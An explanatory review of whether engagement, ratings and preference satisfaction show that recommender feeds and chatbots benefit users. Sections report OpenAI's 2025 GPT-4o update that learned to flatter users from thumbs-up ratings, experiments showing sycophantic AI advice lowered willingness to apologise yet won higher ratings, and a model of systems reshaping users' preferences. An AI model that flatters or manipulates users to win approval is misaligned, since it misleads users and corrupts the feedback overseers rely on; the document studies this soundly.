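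Engagement therefore correctly indicated which set of posts served users better overall, but it indicated the wrong set for political posts. A company that checked only the overall figure would have missed this. Milli and colleagues surveyed people about the top of the feed at a single time, and rating twenty posts one by one is quite unlike scrolling past them. The accounts people follow may also partly reflect what the algorithm showed them earlier, in which case the two sets of posts were less independent than they look.

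A larger trial followed people for six months. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) on their computers. They randomly assigned participants to the platforms' normal rankings or to one of five alternatives. Most alternatives favoured posts that might reduce political hostility, and one added news from reliable sources.

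Across the five alternatives combined, use of X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while use of Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes and use of Reddit by 0.2. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media, and there was no detectable effect on their well-being. If time spent were a reliable sign of benefit, the new rankings would have been good for people on X and bad for people on Facebook. But the changes on X and Facebook amount to only about 20 seconds a day, so a visible effect on anybody's life would be surprising. The trial is therefore better evidence that small changes in use mean little than that large changes mean little.

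### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is often stated as the rule that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Even if a team has checked that longer sessions go with happier users, session length may stop being a good sign of happiness once the team tunes every later version of the feed to make sessions longer.

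The model of Kleinberg and colleagues can illustrate the law. Suppose that whatever makes videos more moreish also makes them better, so that v rises along with p. With W at 1 and q at 0.8 as before, let v be 1.5 + p:

| p | v | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 6 | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.3 | 9 | 2.5 |
| 0.873 | 2.373 | 11.9 | 0 |

Between the first two rows, session length is a good proxy for benefit. A team that surveyed its users at this point would find that people with the new feed watched more and were happier. If the team then made session length its objective, it would keep lengthening sessions beyond the roughly 6.2 videos of the best feed. By 9 videos the user is no better off than she was at the start, and by 11.9 she gains nothing from opening the app.

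The survey was accurate when the team ran it, but it covered only the feeds that existed then, and the team later built feeds unlike any of them. Engineers who search for anything that lengthens sessions will use whatever method is easiest, and making videos hard to leave may be easier than making them good. A platform also has an enormous range of content to search through. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with a party host who could bioengineer his crisps to make guests eat as many as possible.

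Something like this may have happened at X. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. They compared each person's ranking of the values with the values expressed in that person's feed. On their scale, 1 means the two rankings match perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one reverses the other.

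Posts from the accounts people followed scored 0.30, so people had chosen accounts that broadly suited their values. The score for what the algorithm promoted from those posts was −0.15. In a second study, this score was again negative for Democrats but very slightly positive for Republicans.

The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with scores between 0.22 and 0.41, which is some of the clearest evidence that engagement can be a good sign. The posts they replied to scored close to zero, and slightly below zero for Democrats. People often reply to a post because they object to it. Yet according to code that Twitter published in 2023, the algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like.

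Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop. A user argues with a post, and the algorithm treats the argument as interest and shows her more posts to argue with. They say they haven't tested this explanation causally, and their figures for what people liked, reposted and replied to rest on only 961 actions by 149 participants. If they are right, replies might have been a reasonable sign of interest at first, but a worse one once they were used to rank posts.

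Goodhart's law describes a common tendency, but a measure can stay reliable after it becomes a target. In the feed where only q rises, the team could keep lengthening sessions and the user would keep benefiting. To find out which kind of feed it has, the team needs a measure of benefit other than session length, and it has to keep checking that measure as the feed changes. If it then makes the new measure the target, the same problem can return, even if the measure is based on users' survey answers.

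## Are surveys and ratings a better guide than behaviour?

The video app's team could ask viewers what they think of the new feed. The team can ask about things a viewing log leaves out, such as whether someone had meant to stop after five videos or wishes strangers on the platform were politer. It can also ask about a feed that nobody has built yet. But viewers need to have an opinion and a reason to report it accurately, and the team has to decide what to ask.

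Economists have faced this problem for longer than software companies have. Nobody sells clean lakes or the survival of whales, so a government can't look up a price to find out what these are worth to people. In a willingness-to-pay survey, also called contingent valuation, an interviewer describes a change, such as cleaning up a lake, and asks people the most they would pay for it, or whether they would pay a stated sum. Bateman, Langford and colleagues, in *Elicitation and truncation effects in contingent valuation studies*, note that in theory the method can also measure "passive-use" values, meaning what something is worth to people who will never use it.

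In a choice experiment, people choose between packages that differ in several ways, usually including price. For example, viewers might choose between feeds with different amounts of advertising and different monthly fees. An analyst then fits a scoring rule to their choices. If each minute of advertising per hour lowers a feed's score by 0.4 and each dollar of the fee lowers it by 0.8, one minute less of advertising per hour is worth 0.4/0.8 of a dollar, or 50 cents a month. Other hypothetical choices don't involve prices, such as those in the Moral Machine, an online survey about what self-driving cars should do in unavoidable accidents.

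Product teams mostly use questions that take less effort to answer, such as how satisfied someone was with a session, or whether they want more posts like this one, which Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users. They may also put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each item.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues asked shoppers in two malls how much they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil where migrating birds were dying. One group heard that this would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88.

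The average offer was a tenth higher for a hundred times as many birds. That works out at 4 cents per bird in the first group and about 0.04 cents in the third. Peter Diamond and colleagues similarly found that people's offers for three American wilderness areas, of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres, did not differ significantly. They concluded that such surveys don't measure economic preferences.

People may have been offering a suitable donation to a good cause, much as someone might give £10 to a famine appeal without asking how many meals it buys. But the bird survey may have a less damaging explanation. The interviewers also described the three numbers as much less than 1 per cent, less than 1 per cent, and about 2 per cent of the bird population, so someone who cared more about the population than about each bird could reasonably think all three were small.

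Desvousges and colleagues also asked people whether they would pay a fixed amount. Close to 30 per cent of those asked for $250 agreed, and so did close to 30 per cent of those asked for $1,000. When the researchers left out the people asked for $1,000, the estimated average fell to 48 per cent of its former value in one case and 34 per cent in another. For some people, "yes" probably meant that they were in favour of helping birds.

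People answering these surveys don't have to pay anything, and they tend to say they would pay more than they actually would. Economists call this hypothetical bias. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that compared hypothetical with real payments and found a median ratio of 1.35, with some ratios far higher. At the median, people who say they would pay $27 would actually pay $20. The ratio varies too much between studies for anyone to use it to correct a new survey with confidence.

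### A price and a choice that disagree

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a stranger problem in 1971. Consider two bets:

- The safe bet gives a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1.
- The risky bet gives a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

A safe bet and a risky bet can pay almost the same on average, for example $3.95 and $3.94. Many people choose the safe bet when offered both, but put a higher price on the risky one when they value each separately. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 people put a higher price on the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one. Gamblers in a Las Vegas casino later showed the same pattern with their own money, so the use of hypothetical bets can't fully explain it.

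Someone who chooses the safe bet but puts a higher price on the riskier one has stated two preferences that contradict each other, because the bet she prefers should be worth more to her. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that someone naming a price starts from the riskier bet's $16 prize and doesn't adjust it down far enough, while someone choosing between the bets focuses more on the chance of winning.

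Many psychologists have concluded that people often don't have a preference until somebody asks, and then construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. This would also explain the bird results, since hardly any shoppers would already have put a price on 20,000 ducks. If they are right, the team can't find the true preference by removing a distortion from the question, just as an economist couldn't find it by removing the effect of the pension defaults.

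Survey answers are more reliable on some subjects than on others. People know whether they like coffee and give much the same answer however the question is worded. A viewer can probably say whether she enjoyed last night's session. She is less likely to have a settled opinion on how much variety a feed should have, but she will still give a number if a survey asks her to rate its variety from 1 to 5.

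### When courts needed a number

A lot of money was at stake in the argument over these surveys. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, how much Exxon would have to pay depended partly on whether a court would count the loss to Americans who would never visit that coast. Exxon funded research that criticised the surveys, including the work on birds, while the economist Richard Carson led a survey for the State of Alaska.

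In 1993 a panel advising the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a federal agency, said that such surveys could be a reliable starting point for assessing damages if they met strict conditions. The panel was led by the Nobel prize-winning economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. The panel said interviewers should see people in person, describe the programme accurately and ask them to vote for or against it at a stated cost. They should remind people that the money would come out of their own budget and that other, undamaged places exist. They should also check that people understood the question, and test whether the answers changed with the amount of the good on offer.

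Carson's chapter, *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, accepts that a survey can produce results like those for the birds but disputes that such results are typical. Critics had claimed that few tests existed apart from those by Exxon's researchers and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, but Carson counted more than 30, and in most of them people offered more money for more of the good. These tests are good evidence that people can respond to quantity, but weaker evidence that they respond by the right amount, since an offer that rises from $80 to $100 for a hundred times as many birds could also pass.

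If people construct their preferences as they answer, the panel's conditions are also instructions for constructing them well. A person who has thought about her budget and about other coastlines gives a different answer from one who hasn't. The panel had sensible reasons for preferring the first answer, but that was still the panel's own judgement. A five-star rating pop-up that appears while someone is trying to close an app meets almost none of the conditions.

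### The ski resort

Even a survey with none of these faults might ask people about the wrong thing. In *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* (1981), the philosopher Mark Sagoff admitted that he had got a corrupt judge to fix a couple of traffic tickets, saving fifty dollars, and then helped to vote the judge out of office. He drove everywhere and hated the bus, but voted for candidates who promised to tax petrol to pay for public transport. Sagoff explained that we act as consumers to get what we want for ourselves, and as citizens to achieve what we think is right or best for the community.

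Sagoff's best-known example is in *The Allocation and Distribution of Resources* (2007), a chapter of his book *The Economy of the Earth*. The United States Forest Service had decided to lease Mineral King, a wild valley in California, to Walt Disney Enterprises for a $35 million ski resort with room for 14,000 visitors a day. Sagoff asked his students how many had been there or would go if it stayed undeveloped, and about six raised their hands. The others mentioned mosquitoes and the lack of films. Many more said they would visit the resort, but nearly all the students thought the government was wrong to let Disney build it.

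An economist who counted likely visits would conclude that the students wanted the resort, and one who counted votes would conclude the opposite. A survey that asked what they would pay to keep the valley wild would mix the preference behind the visits with the opinion behind the votes. Sagoff thinks this is a mistake because an opinion about what is right rests on reasons, which can be good or bad and should be discussed. He points out that nobody asks economists how much *they* would pay for their belief that policy should be efficient. In *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment*, Keat (1994) repeats one of Sagoff's comparisons, to a court that decides guilt by adding up how strongly the jurors would like each verdict, before they hear any evidence.

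The economist Raymond Kopp replied, in *Environmental economics not dead but thriving*, that people have preferences about how their society behaves as well as about coffee and tea, and that these can include their ethics. He also thinks people trade their principles against other things. He gives to charity because he believes he should, but he gives less in hard times, when he also has to provide for his children. He thinks surveys of what people would pay for a wilderness they'll never see let economists count ethical concerns that earlier economics left out. He suspects that philosophers who object to using people's own preferences want to decide for them how much each thing matters. Another economist, Richard Cookson, argues that Sagoff's criticisms succeed only against dogmatic versions of welfare economics, and that societies whose members disagree need some widely acceptable standard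 for debating policy.

Kopp is right that principles have a price for most people, and a survey can roughly measure it. But he also treats acting on a principle as a personal benefit. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Price, Principle and the Environment*, a review of a later book by Sagoff, describes Sagoff's objection, which resembles Hausman's point about the Senate election. Sagoff wants ancient forests left standing, but not because he expects to benefit from them.

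Keat agrees with much of Sagoff's case but thinks it covers only some answers. Someone who values a clean river may mean that polluting it is wrong. That isn't a claim about her own life, so treating it as a preference misrepresents it. She may instead mean that she enjoys looking at the river, which does concern her own good, but even then she may refuse to name a sum, as she might refuse to put a price on a friendship. Many people do refuse in these surveys, and analysts have tended to regard them as irrational or as trying to influence the result.

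The same confusion can arise on a social media site. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that platforms often get significantly different answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" People answer the first question as consumers and the second as citizens. A viewer may love a cruel joke about a politician and still think the country would be better off without it, and the team cannot learn from more survey data which of her answers to use in the ranking.

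### Asking a few and predicting the rest

Cunningham and colleagues wrote their paper after a workshop where 18 people, most of them from seven large platforms, compared what they knew. Five of the seven platforms were already using survey questions about individual items to rank content. They show the questions to a small random sample of users so that the answers don't come mainly from the few people who click on everything. These answers alone are too few to rank everyone's feed, so YouTube, for instance, trained a model on the responses it received to predict how other users would have answered.

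Models predict people's survey answers poorly. One platform reported that its models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation. The same model could also be more accurate for content about cats than for content about politics. A team that ranks by predicted survey answers is therefore using a proxy for those answers, and the answers are themselves a proxy for what the team wanted to learn.

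Surveying a random sample of users doesn't help if most of them ignore the question. Suppose the app asks 1,000 viewers whether they are happy with the feed, and 50 reply, 40 of whom say yes. The team may report that 80 per cent are happy, but the true share could be anywhere from 4 to 99 per cent because the other 950 didn't answer. It probably isn't near either end, but the team can't estimate it without assuming something about the people who didn't reply. Settings and controls have the same problem, since on most platforms only a few per cent of users use the ones that affect ranking, apart from following accounts.

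Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Several people at the workshop said it was hard to get anything except a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" was a low bar. YouTube once dealt with this by offering the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Some platforms tried different wordings until the answers agreed with their existing measures of quality. Former employees have claimed that Facebook chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, Facebook had already decided that it wanted less misinformation before it surveyed users.

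A quality score rates an item on traits such as how informative or spammy it is, regardless of who is looking at it. Evidence from two companies shows that acting on such scores can reduce use at first and raise it later. Facebook removed some quality adjustments, mainly those against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group.

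The evidence for surveys is thinner. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their predicted survey answers was associated with higher long-term retention, meaning that people kept using the service, but that other surveys were not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this. These findings suggest that a company can ask its users what they want without losing them. But if it keeps only the questions that predict retention, it is still judging its product by use. The 2026 workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe still focused mostly on predicting later use.

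Broader questions, such as how satisfied people are with a platform or with life, come closer to what the team wants to know. But the answers hardly change when the ranking does, so they usually can't help a team that has to choose quickly between two feeds. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its feed and found no difference in general well-being between those who had it and those who didn't. Instagram found that hiding the number of likes reduced reports of unfavourable comparison with others by 2 per cent, but had no detectable effect on well-being. Cunningham and colleagues warn against concluding that platforms have no effect on people's lives.

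### A flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two unusually frank accounts of how it had misread its users' ratings.

According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which each response is scored. The score combines several "reward signals", including whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

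OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' ratings because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes in the same update, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A man tells the chatbot that he is going to put his savings into a shop selling ice sculptures. A frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on predicted thumbs, and a flattering one scores 6 and 9:

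| Weight on main signal and thumbs | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |

The ratings are the same in both rows. Somebody has to choose the weights, and that choice determines whether the model learns to be frank or to flatter.

OpenAI missed the problem in testing. Results from its automatic tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured flattery. A small A/B test, which recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, seemed to show that people liked the new model. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody in that round of testing named flattery.

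The company then chose the figures over the testers' unease "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". It later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test couldn't have corrected the training, because both relied partly on the same kind of evidence. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on those ratings will flatter them more and will also do well in a test that uses such ratings.

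OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and its own checks, including feedback from users, had led it to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. So users' reactions also helped to expose the problem, once many more people had the update and staff were looking for what had gone wrong. If approval had been OpenAI's only standard, the launch would have counted as a success. OpenAI could call the flattery a problem because it had already discouraged it in the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave.

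In its first account of GPT‑4o's flattery, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That remedy still relies on users' approval, though of a kind meant to be better. OpenAI later promised to test for flattery and to block a launch on the strength of testers' judgements even when the A/B results look good, which allows something other than users' approval to overrule it.

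### Do people rate flattery higher?

OpenAI was explaining a single update in retrospect, and several things had changed in it at once. Experiments can isolate the effect of agreement on ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In each case, the forum had judged that the poster was. On average, 11 AI models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of cases. The models date from 2025 or before, so the figure may not hold for current ones.

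The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read either a reply that approved of what they had done or one that agreed with the forum. In the second experiment, half the participants believed that a person had written the reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI model for eight turns. Everyone then answered questions, mostly on seven-point scales. The table gives the estimated difference, in points, between people who got approval and people who got criticism:

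| | First experiment | Second experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People gave better ratings to the replies that left them less willing to make peace. When they wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75 per cent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read approval. A team that compared the two versions by ratings, or by how many people meant to come back, would have released the flattering one.

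In the second experiment, people rated a reply higher when they thought a human had written it, though the words were identical. But it affected their view of the quarrel no more than when they thought a machine had written it. People's ratings of advice are apparently a poor guide to how much it influences them. In a Stanford University (2026) account, senior author Dan Jurafsky says users know that these models flatter them. Participants still often described the flattering model as fair or objective. In an earlier version of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that they did so about as often as other participants described the critical model that way.

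The live chat is weaker evidence than it seems. According to the earlier version, the researchers told one model to treat whatever the user had done as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat it as the opposite. Nobody had established that these 800 people were in the wrong, and the researchers had deliberately chosen ambiguous kinds of quarrel. Some participants were presumably right, in which case the critical model gave them bad advice and deserved its lower ratings. The researchers also had no balanced model for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

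The first two experiments are better evidence on this point because each quarrel had a verdict that didn't depend on the rater. The verdicts came from a Reddit forum, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they may reflect the norms of one group, though the results on the 11 models held up with other judges. To show that ratings reward bad advice, the researchers needed a view of good advice that they couldn't get from the ratings.

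Waiting longer before asking for a rating would help with some kinds of advice. The man with the ice sculptures will find out within a year whether the chatbot was right about his shop. But a woman whom the chatbot persuaded that her sister was to blame may go on believing it and remain satisfied with the chatbot. Her ratings also leave out the view of her sister, who is still waiting for an apology.

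## Would satisfying users' preferences, once known, justify a design?

Suppose the video app's team knew exactly what each viewer wants, how strongly she wants it, and how she would rank any feed the team could build. The doubts about clicks, defaults and survey answers would disappear, but the team would still have to justify the step from "users prefer the new feed" to "users are better off with it", and the step from there to "we ought to build it".

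### Getting what you want

The team could say that being better off simply *is* getting what you prefer. Many welfare economists use this standard, according to *Preferences versus opportunities* (2022). *Desire-fulfillment theory*, a handbook chapter, recounts how earlier economists cared about people's states of mind and used desires to measure them indirectly, while later ones came to treat satisfied preferences as welfare itself rather than as a sign of it.

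On this theory, a preference is satisfied when the thing a person wants happens, whether or not she feels satisfied. If a novelist wants people to read her book after her death, and they do, her preference is satisfied.

The theory is attractive because it doesn't impose anyone else's idea of a good life. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* explains the intuition behind it, which is that the standards for judging how good a life is for the person living it should not be completely alien to her own aims. A stamp collector with no wish to sail can reasonably ask why sailing would make his life better *for him*.

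But people sometimes want things because of false beliefs, and satisfying those preferences may not benefit them. A thirsty man who mistakes bleach for water and is handed the bleach gets the glass he prefers. A defender of preference satisfaction can reply that he wanted the glass only as a means to drinking water, which he didn't get. This reply works less well for a viewer who admires a fraudulent healer and now wants to follow him for its own sake. She gets what she wants every evening, but it is hard to believe that this makes her life better.

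People also want things that have little to do with their own lives. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, discusses a train passenger who chats to a stranger and comes to want the stranger's illness to be cured. If the stranger recovers years later and the passenger never hears of it, the passenger's desire is satisfied, but he doesn't seem any better off.

Harmful preferences raise a different difficulty. Suppose a man wants to send insults to strangers and knows exactly what he is doing. Satisfying this preference may well benefit him, so the theory could be right about his welfare. But his enjoyment seems to be no reason at all to build him a better tool for insulting people. If the team leaves such preferences out when it decides what to build, that is because it thinks they are wrong.

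### What people would want if they knew more

Defenders of the theory usually repair it by counting only some preferences. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show from their "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a good state of mind for choosing. He also excluded antisocial preferences such as those based on malice. The philosopher James Griffin appealed to informed desires, which people form by properly appreciating what they desire. Peter Railton similarly appealed to what a fully informed person would want for her actual self.

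Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models … Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere*, apply the idea to recommender systems. They define considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Because people often lack all of these, Lazar and colleagues call behaviour an unreliable proxy for considered preferences. For example, many users dislike how angry online discussion has become but still respond to posts that provoke outrage.

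Using considered preferences instead deals with the bleach example and probably with the healer example. But someone's considered preference is what she would choose in circumstances that may never occur, and a viewing log records only what she did with the information, options and self-control she had. Even our imaginary team, which knows every actual preference, might not know her considered ones.

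Experiments can help a little. The team could tell a random half of its viewers how long they usually stay once they open the app, and see whether they then open it less often than the other half. That would show how people respond to one fact. To call the result their considered preference, the team would still have to decide that this fact was relevant, that viewers now knew enough, and that they had enough self-control.

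More information doesn't always improve a preference. Someone who watches a vivid film about how sausages are made may never want one again. He is better informed, but his disgust doesn't show that the sausages he used to enjoy were bad for him. An analyst who ignores his disgust must already have some idea of which reactions are reasonable.

A team could also ask people to describe their goals. Lazar and colleagues propose recommenders built on language models, which users could instruct in ordinary language. A viewer could ask for fewer arguments and more chess videos. This would probably be better than guessing from clicks, but her instructions would still express what she wants now, based on what she currently knows.

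Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that the ideal conditions philosophers describe may be impossible to reach. The philosopher Roderick Firth, for example, required his ideal observer to know everything. We can't make a viewer all-knowing and then ask her about the feed. Even if we could, her all-knowing self might have aims quite alien to her own, which would undermine the theory's main attraction.

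A more modest change gives lasting desires more weight than passing ones. Mariqueo-Russell, in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, argues that desire theories can avoid giving fleeting desires the wrong weight by considering a desire's average strength and how long a person has it. For example, the urge to watch one more video may be strong for ten minutes, while the wish to sleep well lasts for years. This change at least uses actual desires, which our team is supposed to know. But it is still a proposal about which desires matter, and someone who thinks life is best lived in the moment will disagree with it.

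### Preferences as evidence

In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) give up the claim that welfare consists in satisfied preferences. They instead treat preferences as evidence of welfare, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. On this view, the fact that some preferences are mistaken or unselfish is a reason to check how good the evidence is, rather than an objection to the theory.

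In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch lists three conditions that Hausman thinks must hold before people's choices count as good evidence of their well-being. People must have true beliefs about their options, be competent judges of what is good for them, and aim at their own good when they choose. A hungry person who gives her sandwich to someone hungrier does not meet the third condition.

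The conditions plainly hold when a viewer switches to larger subtitles. She can see what the setting does, knows whether the words are easier to read, and is acting for her own comfort. Her choice to watch a sixth video at midnight is weaker evidence of what is good for her, because she may be continuing through weakness of will.

To know whether people are competent judges of their own good, we have to know something about what is good for them. Hausman thinks we can rely on platitudes, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. Hersch suggests reading this as a method of calibration. We use platitudes to check whether people chose well in clear cases. If they did, we can trust their choices in similar cases that no platitude covers, such as whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester.

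Hersch objects that we could defend other measures in the same way. Life-satisfaction surveys and life-expectancy figures also agree with the platitudes in clear cases. Viewers might choose the new feed but report more satisfaction and sleep better with the old one. All three measures pass the test, so the team can't use Hausman's account to decide which one to follow. *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015) similarly argues that Hausman and McPherson still need to show that self-interested preferences are reliable evidence of welfare, or the best evidence we have.

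These objections don't refute the view. It still gives designers the most usable advice of any account here, because they can investigate whether users understood their options and whom those users were trying to benefit. Designers can't investigate in the same way whether enjoyment is good and illness bad. Nearly everyone accepts these value judgements, so they are easy to overlook, but agreeing on them doesn't settle how much lost sleep an enjoyable evening is worth.

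*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* defends the older view that satisfying informed preferences constitutes welfare. On either view, the app's team has to find out more than what people prefer.

### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences. People form these when they stop wanting what they can't have, usually without noticing the change. Elster contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want less. The fox no longer has an unsatisfied preference for the grapes, even though eating them might have done it good.

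Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum considered much more serious cases, in which people who have been poor or oppressed all their lives learn to want only what they can realistically get and to be grateful for small comforts. If we judge their well-being by whether they have what they want, we may conclude that they are doing well. Giving extra weight to long-standing desires makes this problem worse, since they may have had these modest desires since childhood.

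Sgarro and Ramachandran (2025), in *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech Platforms*, see the same danger in technology. They say someone who has adapted to low vision or limited internet access may report being as well off online as someone without these disadvantages. Similarly, a company might ask people in a village with a very slow connection which features they care about. People who have never had a working video call may rank video calls last, and the company could cite their answers as a reason not to improve the connection.

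However, a woman with low vision who says that her life online goes well may have adapted by finding good ways to do things, rather than by making the best of a bad situation. She has lived that life, while a fully sighted designer can only imagine it. If he dismisses her contentment as resignation, he refuses to take her word about her own life, and disabled people have often complained of this.

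Besides, everybody's preferences adapt to what is possible. A girl who wasn't good enough to become a professional footballer may grow up to love coaching. It would be absurd and insulting to tell her that she doesn't really want to coach. If we ignored every preference shaped in this way, we would have hardly any left.

How someone came to want something can therefore raise doubts about her preference, but it can't show whether she has lost something valuable or sensibly moved on. A designer can respond to such doubts without overruling anyone. In the village, for example, the company could install a faster connection and let people find out whether they like video calls. But the connection may also change what they want, and the company may then cite their new preferences as proof that it was right to install it.

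### Preferences the product made

People's choices can change their tastes. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research in which people valued something more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. Few people have firm views on which short video to watch next, so a feed may be able to shape their tastes a lot.

Suppose that the team could launch either a feed of short clips or a feed of long films, and that after a year 80 per cent of viewers would have come to prefer whichever kind they had been given. Films would have begun to feel slow to viewers used to clips, and clips would have begun to feel silly to viewers used to films. Those preferences could be a reason to keep the feed, but they can't show that the team chose the right one, because just as many viewers would have preferred the other feed if the team had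 launched it.

Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model of this problem. In the usual model of reinforcement learning, one fixed reward function scores everything a system does. In theirs, a person's reward function depends on her "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state. The same action can therefore score differently once her cognitive state has changed.

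Their main example is about a man called Bob. Each day, a system can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or it can leave him alone, in which case he returns to his original state. The original Bob scores a day of being left alone at 10 and a day of conspiracy theories at −100. Bob the conspiracy theorist scores them at −100 and 100. Over three days, starting with the original Bob, the totals are:

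| Preferences used to judge | Leave him alone | Show him conspiracy theories every day |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Those he has as each day begins | 30 | 100 |
| Those he has at the end | 30 | 300 |

The system should leave Bob alone according to his earlier preferences, but convert him according to his later ones. Scoring each day by the preferences he holds that day also favours converting him, because he hates the first day (−100) and loves the next two (200 in total). Over only two days, the same method would have favoured leaving him alone, by 20 to 0. So the team could know all of Bob's preferences perfectly and still not know what to do, because it would have to decide which of them to follow.

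According to Carroll and colleagues, companies are already making this decision without saying so. Training a recommender system to maximise clicks over time is close to judging by users' current preferences. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers is close to judging by their later preferences, which may help explain why chatbots flatter people.

Designing the system to satisfy Bob's original preferences also has problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, it will keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet although being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him to write poetry, and keeps pushing him after he has come to hate it.

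Carroll and colleagues compare Bob's case with a second one that has exactly the same scores. Diana is tired, scrolling on her phone on the couch, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to bother her. If it nudges her to exercise, she will have more energy and be glad of the nudges. Many people would approve of at least some nudging here, though it might also be paternalistic. They might still think the system should leave Bob alone, because conspiracy theories are bad for him. A rule that uses only the scores has to treat Bob and Diana alike, so anyone who wants to protect Bob and nudge Diana must appeal to something else, such as the value of true beliefs or of health.

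A critic could object that if the original Bob really dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would have scored it far below −100, but the later Bob could then raise his own score, and so on without end. Adding the scores also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs, which Carroll and colleagues don't claim to have shown. If the scores aren't comparable, the total for current preferences means very little, but the original and later Bobs still disagree.

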